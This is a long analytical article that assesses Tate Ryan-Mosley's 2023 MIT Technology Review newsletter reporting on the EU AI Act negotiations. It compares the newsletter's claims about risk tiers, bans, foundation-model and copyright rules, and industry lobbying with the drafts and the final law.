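# Tate Ryan-Mosley's reporting on the EU AI Act negotiations in 2023

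## The newsletter, the negotiations and the risk tiers

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, puts conditions on a larger group and leaves most uses alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, the EU's institutions agreed on its content in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. For nearly all of 2023 the law existed only as competing drafts, and readers outside Europe depended on journalists to learn what the drafts contained and which parts might last. Tate Ryan-Mosley, senior tech policy reporter at the American magazine MIT Technology Review, was one of those journalists and wrote the magazine's weekly policy newsletter, The Technocrat.

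The magazine launched The Technocrat and four sister newsletters in late 2022. In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards (2023), it reported almost 400,000 subscribers across the five and listed a weekday for each, with Melissa Heikkilä writing about AI on Mondays and Ryan-Mosley about tech policy on Fridays. The AI Act fell under both beats, so both reporters covered it, and readers can easily confuse their articles. Before moving to policy, Ryan-Mosley was a data and audio reporter interested in the social and political effects of new technology, according to an older staff biography, MIT Technology Review's *Tate Ryan-Mosley*. Before that, they were a researcher at the magazine and a technology consultant to big companies.

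Four of Ryan-Mosley's pieces from 2023 bear on the Act:

- 27 March: *An Early Guide To Policymaking On Generative AI*, which starts from questions that students and professors were asking about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model.
- 16 June: *Five big takeaways from Europe's AI Act*, e-mailed two days after the European Parliament voted on its draft.
- August: a piece on emotion recognition, meaning AI that infers a person's feelings or intentions from biometric data such as face or voice.
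- December: *Why the EU AI Act was so hard to agree on*, which went out to subscribers shortly before negotiators announced a deal on Saturday 9 December. Rhiannon Williams, who wrote the magazine's daily newsletter, recommended it two days later under the same headline, *Why the EU AI Act was so hard to agree on* (2023).

The March and June pieces are explainers, and Williams likewise presented the December one as a guide to the sticking points and what would come next. In June Ryan-Mosley worked from the draft and public statements, including comments that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice president, made to reporters on the day of the vote. Ryan-Mosley's only direct exchange in that issue was with the author Elizabeth Renieris, about a welfare algorithm in Jordan. The June issue contains no scoop about the Act, so its value depends on whether it gave newcomers to EU lawmaking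 an accurate picture.

### Three drafts

The Commission proposes an EU regulation. The proposal then needs the agreement of the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments negotiate and vote. Parliament and the Council each work out their own amendments first. New America's *What Should U.S. Policymakers Know about the AI Act (So Far)?* describes the usual order. Specialised working groups prepare the Council's position, generally before Parliament has one. In Parliament, the committees in charge elect a rapporteur, the member who leads the report and suggests amendments, and the full chamber then settles its position.

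The Council adopted its position on the AI Act in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament had half a year longer to react to ChatGPT, and *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (Meyer, 2023) described lawmakers scrambling to update a bill that the Commission had written two years earlier. Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023 with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*. The first trilogue began the same evening. Trilogues are closed-door talks in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a single text of a law, and New America calls them the most secretive part of EU policymaking.

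Ryan-Mosley quickly explained that the vote set out what Parliament would ask for in negotiations and did not make law. The final Act would have to reconcile the drafts of all three institutions, which "vary a lot", and readers should not expect clarity soon. That warning mattered because the newsletter opened with the vote's overwhelming majority and the claim by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, that the law would set a global standard. Ryan-Mosley also reminded readers in several of the five takeaways that the other institutions might not agree.

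The newsletter left out, though, that the three institutions had unequal roles in the negotiations. Only Parliament and the Council had to approve the result. The Commission had supplied the text that both were amending, and in a trilogue it acts largely as a broker. The claim that the drafts "vary a lot" also needs some qualification, because all three sorted AI by risk, with banned uses at the top, a heavily regulated group beneath and disclosure duties below that. They disagreed about what belonged in each group. Parliament alone wanted to ban emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and to count social media feeds as high-risk. It had also written the most detailed duties for foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks).

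The opening lines also contain a smaller error, which comes from explaining Brussels politics to Americans. Ryan-Mosley wrote that "EU lawmakers filed a new antitrust lawsuit against Google" on the day of the vote. The Commission had sent Google a statement of objections, the formal charge sheet in a case that the Commission itself investigates and decides. No lawmakers took part, and no court was involved at that stage. The error does not concern the AI Act, but it blurs the distinction between executive and legislature that readers need to follow the newsletter's next paragraphs.

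Ryan-Mosley expected it to take "around two years" before the rules applied. The bans took effect roughly on that schedule, in February 2025, but the rest took longer. Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. In June 2026 Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postpones and changes parts of the law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval at the end of that month. The most demanding part of the Act, the duties for the main list of high-risk uses, now starts to apply on 2 December 2027, four and a half years after the newsletter. Ryan-Mosley could hardly have foreseen an amending law, but two years was optimistic even in June 2023, when the trilogue had only just begun and any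 deal would still need formal adoption and a transition period.

### From banned to unregulated

The Act bases most of its duties on an AI system's purpose, so the same technique can be unrestricted in one product and illegal in another. A company finds out which risk tier its product falls into by checking the tiers in order, starting with the highest.

A company first checks whether its system is on the list of banned practices. The list includes social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) used social scoring as an example of the "unacceptable" level of risk. Nobody may sell or use such a system in the EU, and no safeguard would make it legal.

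If no ban applies, the company checks whether its system is high-risk, which means the company may sell it only after meeting a set of duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, hiring, policing and border control.

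Software that marks exams is in Annex III. Its developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must find and reduce risks to students for as long as the product is in use. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The provider must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, give schools instructions, and design the software so that a teacher can question and overrule a mark. The system must then pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets all of these requirements. For exam software, as for most of Annex III, the provider carries out this check itself, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which toys and kettles also carry. The school's duties include putting a competent person in charge of oversight.

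The main danger in the limited-risk tier, below high risk, is deception. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) gives chatbots and deepfakes as the standard examples. The provider of a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. High-risk systems can carry these duties as well. All other systems, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest tier and have almost no obligations under the Act.

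Large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT do not fit these risk tiers, since they have no single use to classify. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. The Act still takes a risk-based approach to everything else, even after the 2026 amendments, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the press release on that vote, presents as simplification.

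### What the June summary got right

Ryan-Mosley wrote that the Act introduces restrictions "based on how dangerous lawmakers predict an AI application could be". "Predict" is accurate because lawmakers drew up the categories in advance, and a product's purpose determines its category whether or not the product has hurt anyone. Villegas Bravo (2024) made the same point in *Summary*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, writing of "preconceived risks".

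However, the newsletter covered only the top half of the scale, the banned and high-risk uses. Ryan-Mosley mentioned the duty to label AI-generated content under the heading of generative AI, but didn't indicate that disclosure duties form a separate tier. She left out the bottom tier. Since the five takeaways were three bans and two sets of "new restrictions", a reader could reasonably have concluded that the EU was about to regulate AI in general. Heikkilä was clearer in December, when she wrote in an article reposted by AIPressRoom that the vast majority of AI uses would get "a free pass".

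Ryan-Mosley's description of the high-risk tier was also thin. She mentioned limits on use and "requirements around transparency", but not the requirement that takes companies the most effort, which is to do the work on risk, data and oversight before the product goes on sale. The EU has long regulated machinery and toys this way. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst (2026) tell American lawyers that the Act is at its core "structured on Europe's product safety regime".

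Ryan-Mosley instead compared the AI Act to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, probably because it was familiar to readers who had followed the fights over Facebook and TikTok. Both laws add duties in steps, but the DSA's steps depend on the kind and size of a service, while the AI Act's depend on what a system is used for. Under the DSA, a web host has fewer obligations than a marketplace, and the heaviest fall on "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the AI Act, a two-person start-up that sells exam-marking software is in the high-risk tier, and a giant's spam filter is not. The DSA also mostly governs how a service is run, whereas the AI Act sets requirements that must be met before a system goes on the market. Kaminski and Selbst's product-safety comparison is the better guide to what a company has to do.

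Ryan-Mosley's statement that businesses would have to "submit their own risk assessments" on how they use AI is too broad a description of the AI Act. Most businesses that use AI submit nothing. The provider of a high-risk system assesses its risks, but keeps the file and shows it to the authorities when they ask. The same mix-up may explain the statement, which closely describes the DSA's rules for very large platforms. Those platforms must assess the risks of their services every year and report to the Commission.

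Ryan-Mosley's statement was partly true of some businesses under Parliament's 2023 draft, and it is true of fewer under the final Act. The draft would have required organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before putting it to use, and all but the smaller firms would have had to notify the national authority during the assessment. A provider who thought its Annex III product posed no significant risk would have had to send the authority a reasoned notification. The final Act weakened both requirements. The rights assessment now binds mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must notify the authority of the results. A provider who claims an exemption must document its reasoning but does not have to argue its case to the authority beforehand.

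### The fifth takeaway: recommendation algorithms

Ryan-Mosley reported that Parliament had assigned recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos a user sees next, to the high-risk category, "an escalation from the other proposed bills". Under this proposal, Ryan-Mosley wrote, platforms would face much more scrutiny of how the algorithms work. But this was one institution's draft, and a provision in it could be far from becoming law.

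Parliament did raise the risk tier, but only for some recommender systems. It added to Annex III the systems that social media platforms classed as very large under the DSA use to recommend user-generated content. In June 2023 those platforms included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter. The wording did not cover small social networks, a film service's suggestions or the "customers also bought" row in an online shop. Ryan-Mosley's heading specified social media, but she did not mention the size threshold, which determined who would have to comply.

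The amendment would have required a company such as TikTok to treat its feed much like the exam software, with ongoing risk management, data checks, documentation, logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment. Ryan-Mosley also wrote that tech companies "could be more liable for the impact of user-generated content". The high-risk duties do not make platforms liable for what their users post, and the DSA still shields hosts from liability for illegal material they do not know about. Liability could have arisen indirectly through a separate AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025. It would have made it easier for injured people to sue a provider that had breached its high-risk duties. Ryan-Mosley reasonably hedged with "could" but did not explain how the liability would arise.

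Negotiators dropped the item during the trilogue, and Annex III of the final Act has no entry for recommender systems. Its eighth area, justice and democratic processes, does include AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Parliament had added that item too, right next to the social media clause in its draft. Heikkilä's December article, as reposted by AIPressRoom, named recommender systems and spam filters as examples of uses that had escaped regulation.

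Although they escaped scrutiny under the AI Act, the DSA already obliges online platforms to set out the main criteria behind their recommendations. Very large platforms must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and their yearly risk assessments must cover risks from their algorithms. Much of the scrutiny that Ryan-Mosley told readers to expect from the AI Act was therefore already coming from the DSA, which Ryan-Mosley had used as a comparison. The big platforms had to comply with it from August 2023, two months after the newsletter went out.

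## Bans on biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and social scoring

The first three takeaways in the June newsletter concerned bans, which the Act collects in Article 5. The Commission's 2021 draft of that article banned subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of real-time biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, usually by face, as they pass through a public place. Parliament widened all four bans and added five more, among them emotion recognition and predictive policing. Small differences in wording matter because companies that break the final bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

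### Emotion recognition

Ryan-Mosley reported that the European Parliament's draft would ban AI that tries to recognise emotions "in policing, schools, and workplaces". The ban in the text Parliament adopted also covered border management, where the EU had funded the technology. In 2018 the EU announced funding for iBorderCtrl, a system for questioning migrants, with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. In September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice refused access to documents about the project, citing commercial interests, according to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition*.

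The newsletter correctly reported that the other two drafts contained no such ban, and predicted "a political fight to come". The Commission's and the Council's drafts required only disclosure for most emotion recognition, and classed only some police and border uses as high-risk. Marda, of the free-expression group Article 19, and Jakubowska, of the digital rights network EDRi, objected that labelling the technology mostly "low" risk would legitimise it and might even encourage its adoption.

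In August 2023 Ryan-Mosley returned to the subject in an article on the science of emotion recognition and why regulators were targeting it. Much of the industry builds on work that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen did half a century ago. They theorised that a handful of facial expressions correspond to basic emotions and that people everywhere understand these expressions. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* calls this theory hotly debated, since researchers have found large differences between cultures and individuals.

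A recital in Parliament's draft (one of the explanatory notes that precede an EU law's articles) lists three shortcomings of emotion recognition. A scowl is an unreliable sign of anger because an angry person may not scowl, and it is not specific to anger because a scowling person may only be concentrating. A system that works on one group of people may also fail on another, because how people show emotion varies with context and culture.

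Besides the weak science, officials worried about who would act on the results. Weak science alone hardly explains a ban, since plenty of software that works badly is legal. In a statement, US senator Ron Wyden welcomed the EU's plans and called the technology little more than "digital palm reading". He warned that employers could use it to justify flawed hiring decisions and that police could pursue people on false assumptions. Stephen Bonner of Britain's data protection regulator told Tech Monitor that there was "no legitimate evidence this technology can work". He set a "very low" bar for investigating companies that used it.

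Marda and Jakubowska went further. Biometric Update's *Consultants see small roll now for emotion recognition but skeptics remain* reported that they wanted a ban even if the systems became accurate, because reading people's inner states threatens privacy, free expression and the right against self-incrimination. If accuracy were the only problem, lawmakers could set a standard and let vendors try to meet it. But an accurate system would strengthen the objection about rights, because an employer could then find out what staff had chosen not to show.

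Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes restrictions on new technology, called a crackdown a mistake and most of the criticism misguided. He blamed "anti-tech groups" for the momentum behind the criticism and complained that critics ignored the potential benefits. In the version that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted in September 2023, he also accused the critics of contradicting themselves. His point about benefits is a stronger argument against a blanket ban than against Parliament's draft, which banned the technology in four settings where one side holds power over the other and left it legal, though often high-risk, elsewhere.

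Parliament won part of the ban it wanted on emotion recognition. Article 5 of the final Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover police and border authorities, whose systems are classed as high-risk instead. A successor to iBorderCtrl could therefore be lawful if it met the requirements for high-risk systems, even though lawmakers kept their doubts about the science in the final recitals.

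The newsletter mentioned that vendors claim to detect when a student does not understand the material and when a driver is falling asleep. The final Act treats these two uses very differently. A recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition, and gives the detection of tiredness in professional pilots and drivers as an example. A camera that watches a lorry driver's eyelids and sounds an alarm is therefore outside the ban, although the cab is a workplace. If the same camera also scored the driver's anger, the haulage firm would need a medical or safety reason for using it. In a family car, the ban would not cover the anger feature, because nobody is at work or at school, but the feature would still count as high-risk.

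The drowsy driver in Ryan-Mosley's example was a harder case under Parliament's June 2023 text. Its definition of emotion recognition also covered "thoughts" and "states of mind", and its ban had no safety exception. A haulage firm that wanted to use drowsiness alarms might therefore have had to argue that sleepiness was neither an emotion nor a state of mind. The ban never covered private motorists, though the example could easily have led readers to think that Parliament wanted drowsiness alarms out of cars.

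Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), schools may not use emotion recognition to infer pupils' attention or interest. The guidelines extend "workplace" to recruitment, so an employer may not scan candidates' faces for enthusiasm in a video interview. The safety exception is narrow under the guidelines and does not cover general monitoring of staff stress. Article 5 bars a call centre from tracking anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers'. Software that guesses mood from written text alone is also outside the ban, because such text is not biometric data. As the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, the guidelines are not binding, and courts may interpret Article 5 differently.

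### Real-time biometric identification

In her second takeaway, Ryan-Mosley predicted "a major legislative battle" over real-time biometrics. She reported that policing groups opposed a ban and considered the technology necessary for modern policing, and that some countries, "like France", planned to use more facial recognition. The French Senate had voted that week for a bill to try the technology in public places. France's law for the 2024 Olympics, passed in May, allowed software to search camera footage for events such as crowd surges or abandoned bags, but not to recognise faces.

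The Commission's draft would have allowed police to use live biometric identification when they needed it to find victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. The Commission argued that the public interest outweighed the risks in those situations. The Council's text of December 2022 widened these exceptions by dropping the requirement that a threat be imminent, adding threats to critical infrastructure and lengthening the list of crimes.

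Parliament deleted every exception to the ban and the words that had confined it to law enforcement, so it would have applied to the operator of a shopping centre or stadium as well as to the police. The newsletter presented the dispute as one between lawmakers and police, so readers could not have learned from it that private companies would lose the technology too.

The Commission thought that strict conditions could make live facial recognition acceptable in a few cases, and most of Parliament did not. The disagreement comes from how the technology works. To find one missing child in a railway station, the system has to scan the face of everyone who walks past and compare it with a reference database. A judge can limit whom the police look for and for how long, but the system still has to scan all the other passengers. The Commission acknowledged that such systems could create "a feeling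 of constant surveillance" and discourage people from attending demonstrations.

The final text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, is much closer to the governments' position. Police may use real-time identification for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
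- to locate or identify a suspect in one of the crimes listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape or terrorism, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Suppose police want to use real-time biometric identification to find an abducted teenager at a station. Their country must already have passed a law allowing such searches. The police must have assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database, although in an emergency they may register it later. They must then get permission from a court or an independent authority, limited in time and place, and may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. If there is no time to ask first, they can start at once but must apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. They must also notify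 the data protection and market surveillance authorities of each use, and nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on a match.

After the December deal, EDRi complained that the EU had, for the first time, moved to legalise live facial recognition in public. Read literally, this is too strong, because Article 5 gives police no new power. A government that wants to use the technology must still legislate, and it may decline to do so or pass stricter rules. EU data protection law already allowed police to process biometric data where strictly necessary and where national law permitted it. But the complaint is fair if the deal is compared with the full ban Parliament had voted for, which would have overridden any national law. Under the deal, a government can point to a list of purposes that the EU has approved.

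The final ban is also narrower than Parliament's in two ways that attracted less attention. It covers only law enforcement, so a shop that scans customers' faces is instead subject to data protection law and the high-risk rules. It also covers only live use, whereas Parliament wanted to ban searches of recorded footage too, unless a judge had authorised them in connection with a serious crime that had already happened. The final Act classified such searches as high-risk and let police seek authorisation up to 48 hours after starting.

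In 2025, Hungary outlawed Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, which shows why the second difference matters. Attending a banned march is a petty offence, far below the threshold for live identification, so running the system in real time would break Article 5. If police take pictures and search for matches later, Article 5's ban does not apply, and the high-risk duties that would govern the search do not start until December 2027.

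### The national security exemption

Military and national security agencies, like police, had an interest in the bans. The Commission's draft exempted AI that states develop or use exclusively for military purposes. The Council added an exemption for national security, and governments could cite an EU founding treaty under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Parliament's position had no such exemption, and the June newsletter did not mention the issue.

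As the governments wanted, the final Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service can be exempt too. The word "exclusively" provides some protection, because a system built for spies comes under the Act once police use it to investigate crime. The distinction is hardest to apply to terrorism, which is both a crime and a threat to national security. Police need authorisation to scan a crowd for a terrorist suspect, but the Act does not require it of an intelligence service scanning the same crowd for national security reasons. National law and human rights law still apply, though their strength varies by country.

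### Predictive policing

Ryan-Mosley put predictive policing and biometrics under one heading, as a ban on both "in public spaces", but only the biometric ban was limited to such spaces. Parliament's other ban covered software that assesses how likely people are to offend or reoffend, based on profiling, personality traits, location or past crimes, and it would have applied in a probation office as well as on the street. It included administrative offences, and a recital named fraud prediction systems. The Commission and the Council had both chosen to classify such assessments by police as high-risk rather than ban them.

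The final ban prohibits using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It outlaws software that marks someone as a likely burglar because of their debts, nationality and type of car, but allows software that helps a detective assess a suspect whom objective facts, such as a fingerprint at the scene, already link to the crime. This leaves many uses open to dispute, because a police force can add a verifiable fact to a profile and argue that the prediction is no longer based solely on profiling. The final version no longer covers administrative offences.

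The newsletter's wording might have made readers think of software that predicts which neighbourhoods will have burglaries so that police can patrol them. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not in principle cover such forecasts, because they assess places rather than individuals. It may apply if police use an area's score to judge a particular person who lives there.

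### Social scoring

The third takeaway contains the clearest factual mistake of the three. Ryan-Mosley wrote that the draft would outlaw "social scoring by public agencies", which described the Commission's 2021 version. Parliament had deleted "by public authorities or on their behalf" from both the ban and its explanatory recital, so its text also covered companies. The Council had extended the ban to private actors six months earlier, so Parliament and the Council agreed on this point by the time of the newsletter, and the final Act follows them.

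The newsletter also described social scoring too broadly, as using data on social behaviour "to make generalizations and profiles". The Act bans such scoring only when it leads to someone being treated badly in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

Ryan-Mosley was right, however, to warn that social scoring was a less simple issue than its association with China suggested. She pointed out that lenders, insurers, employers and advertisers already judge people by their behaviour. Her newsletter described the ban as covering only public agencies, which would have left most of these businesses unaffected. The ban also covers companies, so her warning was more relevant than her summary implied.

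The guidelines show how the two conditions work for such businesses. A bank may use AI to score a mortgage applicant on income, debts and repayment history, because those facts bear on whether the applicant can repay. A lender that refuses a home loan because of unrelated personal characteristics may be breaking the law. An insurer can charge a motorist more if a device in the car records dangerous driving, as long as the increase is proportionate. It cannot raise the price of someone's life insurance using spending records bought from a bank if those records have no bearing on the risk. Personalised advertising is usually not banned, because the ban applies only when the score leads to detrimental treatment.

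Scoring that passes this test may still be high-risk under Annex III, which lists credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and job applicant screening. Most of the everyday practices Ryan-Mosley mentioned are therefore legal but regulated.

### Bans outside the newsletter's list

Four of the eight bans in the original Article 5 did not appear among the takeaways. Two of the four were in the Commission's first draft. They ban AI that manipulates people into decisions they would not otherwise have made and AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Both apply only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

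Parliament added the other two bans, which were part of the debate over biometric surveillance that the newsletter described. One prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras, the method that made the American company Clearview AI notorious. It has no exception for the police. The other covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics. Parliament's version included gender, migration status and disability. The ban in the final Act is limited to race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, and it allows police to categorise biometric data in some cases. The Digital Omnibus has since added two further bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

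## Generative AI, foundation models and lobbying

To write the March 2023 guide, published three months before Parliament's vote, Ryan-Mosley spent several days reading and contacting experts about what generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, would mean for lawmakers. GPT-4 was the most prominent release, but Google, Nvidia, Adobe and Baidu had all announced their own projects. Ryan-Mosley wrote that the technology was not new, but that "its policy implications are months if not years from being understood".

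That estimate turned out to be about right. The EU's rules for the models behind such products did not apply until August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

Drafting in Brussels, however, was already well under way. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Parliament's two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, presented a definition of general-purpose AI that would "very much cover" it, according to Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023). Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. Its popularity may have surprised them, but OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier language model, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act.

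### Models without a single use

Sorting AI by use works well when a product has one use. An adviser to the EU recalled in Fortune (2024) that most early discussions were about narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or credit scoring, and that generative AI "nearly undid" the law.

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, a start-up that built exam-marking software on top of GPT-4 would have been responsible for the quality of the training data, because marking exams is a high-risk use. But OpenAI chose most of those data, and the start-up cannot see them. OpenAI never offered GPT-4 specifically for marking exams, so the duties would have fallen on the start-up, even though it was less able to carry them out.

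Moving all the duties to OpenAI creates a different problem, because nobody can test a model for every purpose a customer might think of. The same model drafts contracts, writes poems and summarises medical notes. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that this problem arose because policymakers spent a decade designing their tools around predictive AI, which differs from generative AI in its training, outputs and supply chain.

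The Council tried three approaches to regulating general-purpose AI before Parliament had settled on one. An early draft exempted these systems unless someone gave them a regulated purpose, and whoever did so took on all the provider's duties. In May 2022 the French government, which was chairing the Council's meetings, replaced this with a much stricter text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). Any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose would have had to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data and documentation. The rules covered open-source systems but exempted small and medium-sized companies. A provider could avoid these requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect that customers would ignore them.

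In December 2022, governments adopted a position that kept the principle but postponed the details. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Commission would consult, study the costs and then specify in a later legal act which high-risk requirements applied and how. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It had a point, because almost any capable language model may be used for something high-risk, so the high-risk category would no longer have distinguished between products.

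Parliament wanted to regulate the model itself. Article 28b of its June 2023 position, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament, 2023), would have required foundation model providers to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources for bias, test the model with independent experts, document it for the companies building on it and register it in an EU database. These duties would have applied before release, regardless of how the model was later used. The start-up with the exam software would still have had to meet the high-risk rules, but OpenAI would have had to give it the information it needed to do so.

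### The copyright error

The most serious mistake in the June newsletter is the claim, in Ryan-Mosley's fourth takeaway, that Parliament's draft would "ban the use of any copyrighted material" in the training of large language models. Article 28b contained no such ban. It required providers of generative AI to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data, which makes sense only if they were allowed to use such data.

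The clause also left existing copyright law unchanged. For text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, a 2019 EU directive allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has opted out. Lawyers disagree about how far that permission covers generative AI. A developer that ignored a newspaper's opt-out could be breaking copyright law rather than the clause.

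Because copyright is automatic, an actual ban on "any" copyrighted material would have excluded almost every recent book, article and blog post, even those a developer had paid to use. GPT-4 could not have stayed on the European market in its existing form. Parliament was asking the makers of language models to disclose what they had used, but readers who believed the newsletter would have expected a fight over whether the models could exist in Europe.

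The mistake may have come from the abandoned idea of banning training on copyrighted material. Reuters reported in April 2023 that some members of Parliament had wanted such a ban but settled for transparency instead. Parliament's press release on the day of the vote described the summaries correctly.

The final Act still requires providers to summarise their training content, but the summary must cover everything they used, so they do not have to work out which parts are under copyright. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect copyright holders' opt-outs.

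### First rules for generative AI?

Ryan-Mosley also called Parliament's draft the first to propose rules for generative AI. Parliament was the first of the three institutions to name generative AI in its legal text and set specific duties for it. But the Council had written rules that covered the technology a year earlier. The French draft of May 2022 listed "audio and video generation" and "question answering" among the functions of general-purpose AI, six months before ChatGPT came out. The Commission's original proposal already had disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes.

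The newsletter's statement that AI-generated content would need a label was more accurate, although broader than the draft. Parliament's text required generative systems to make clear to people that they were dealing with AI, and anyone who used a system to make a deepfake to disclose it. It did not require a label on every generated paragraph or picture.

The final Act comes closer to Ryan-Mosley's description. Companies that offer systems for generating text, images, audio or video must label the output with marks that other software can detect. The Act still requires visible disclosure mainly for deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on meeting the transparency duties. Systems already on the market when those duties took effect had until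 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

The takeaway left out the general duties for foundation models, which were arguably more important than what it included. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, called these duties "perhaps the most significant change" from the earlier drafts. Companies spent the next six months trying to remove them.

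### The lobbying campaign

Ryan-Mosley expected the tech industry to pressure the Commission and the member states, but it had already begun to do so. In 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine published the paper a few days after the June newsletter. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

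In the AI Now Institute's *The global battle to regulate AI is just beginning*, Sarah Myers West described lobbying by Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as part of "an emerging playbook" for shaping policy in their favour. West is managing director of a think tank that studies the industry's power.

More than 150 executives from European companies, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, joined the lobbying on 30 June 2023 with an open letter warning that Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. They objected in particular to heavy regulation of foundation models regardless of how the models were used. Most of these companies did not build foundation models but wanted to buy or adapt them, and feared that developers would keep the best ones out of Europe.

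Open-source developers objected more narrowly to Article 28b because it applied to models that anyone could download for free. A university group might therefore have faced the same quality-management and registration duties as Google. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, asked lawmakers in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* to cover only models that met certain criteria for capability and versatility. It accepted "robust oversight" of commercially released models.

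Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two small European companies, did the most to change governments' minds. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in spring 2023, and by the autumn it had released a well-regarded open model. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of its advisers and held shares in the company. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, built language models for businesses and public agencies. In early November 2023 it announced a funding round of about $500 million from backers including Bosch, SAP and the retail group Schwarz. Both companies argued that the Act should regulate applications and not the underlying models. As national champions, they were harder for their governments to dismiss than Google might have been.

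### The revolt of November 2023

By late October, negotiators were converging on a compromise, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. At a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's officials walked out.

The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper about a week later. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities, limits and testing. The EU would impose no penalties at first but could introduce them if companies repeatedly broke the codes.

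France's position was a striking reversal, since a French presidency had produced the strict draft of May 2022, before Mistral existed. However, a presidency drafts to find agreement among governments, not simply to record its own preferences.

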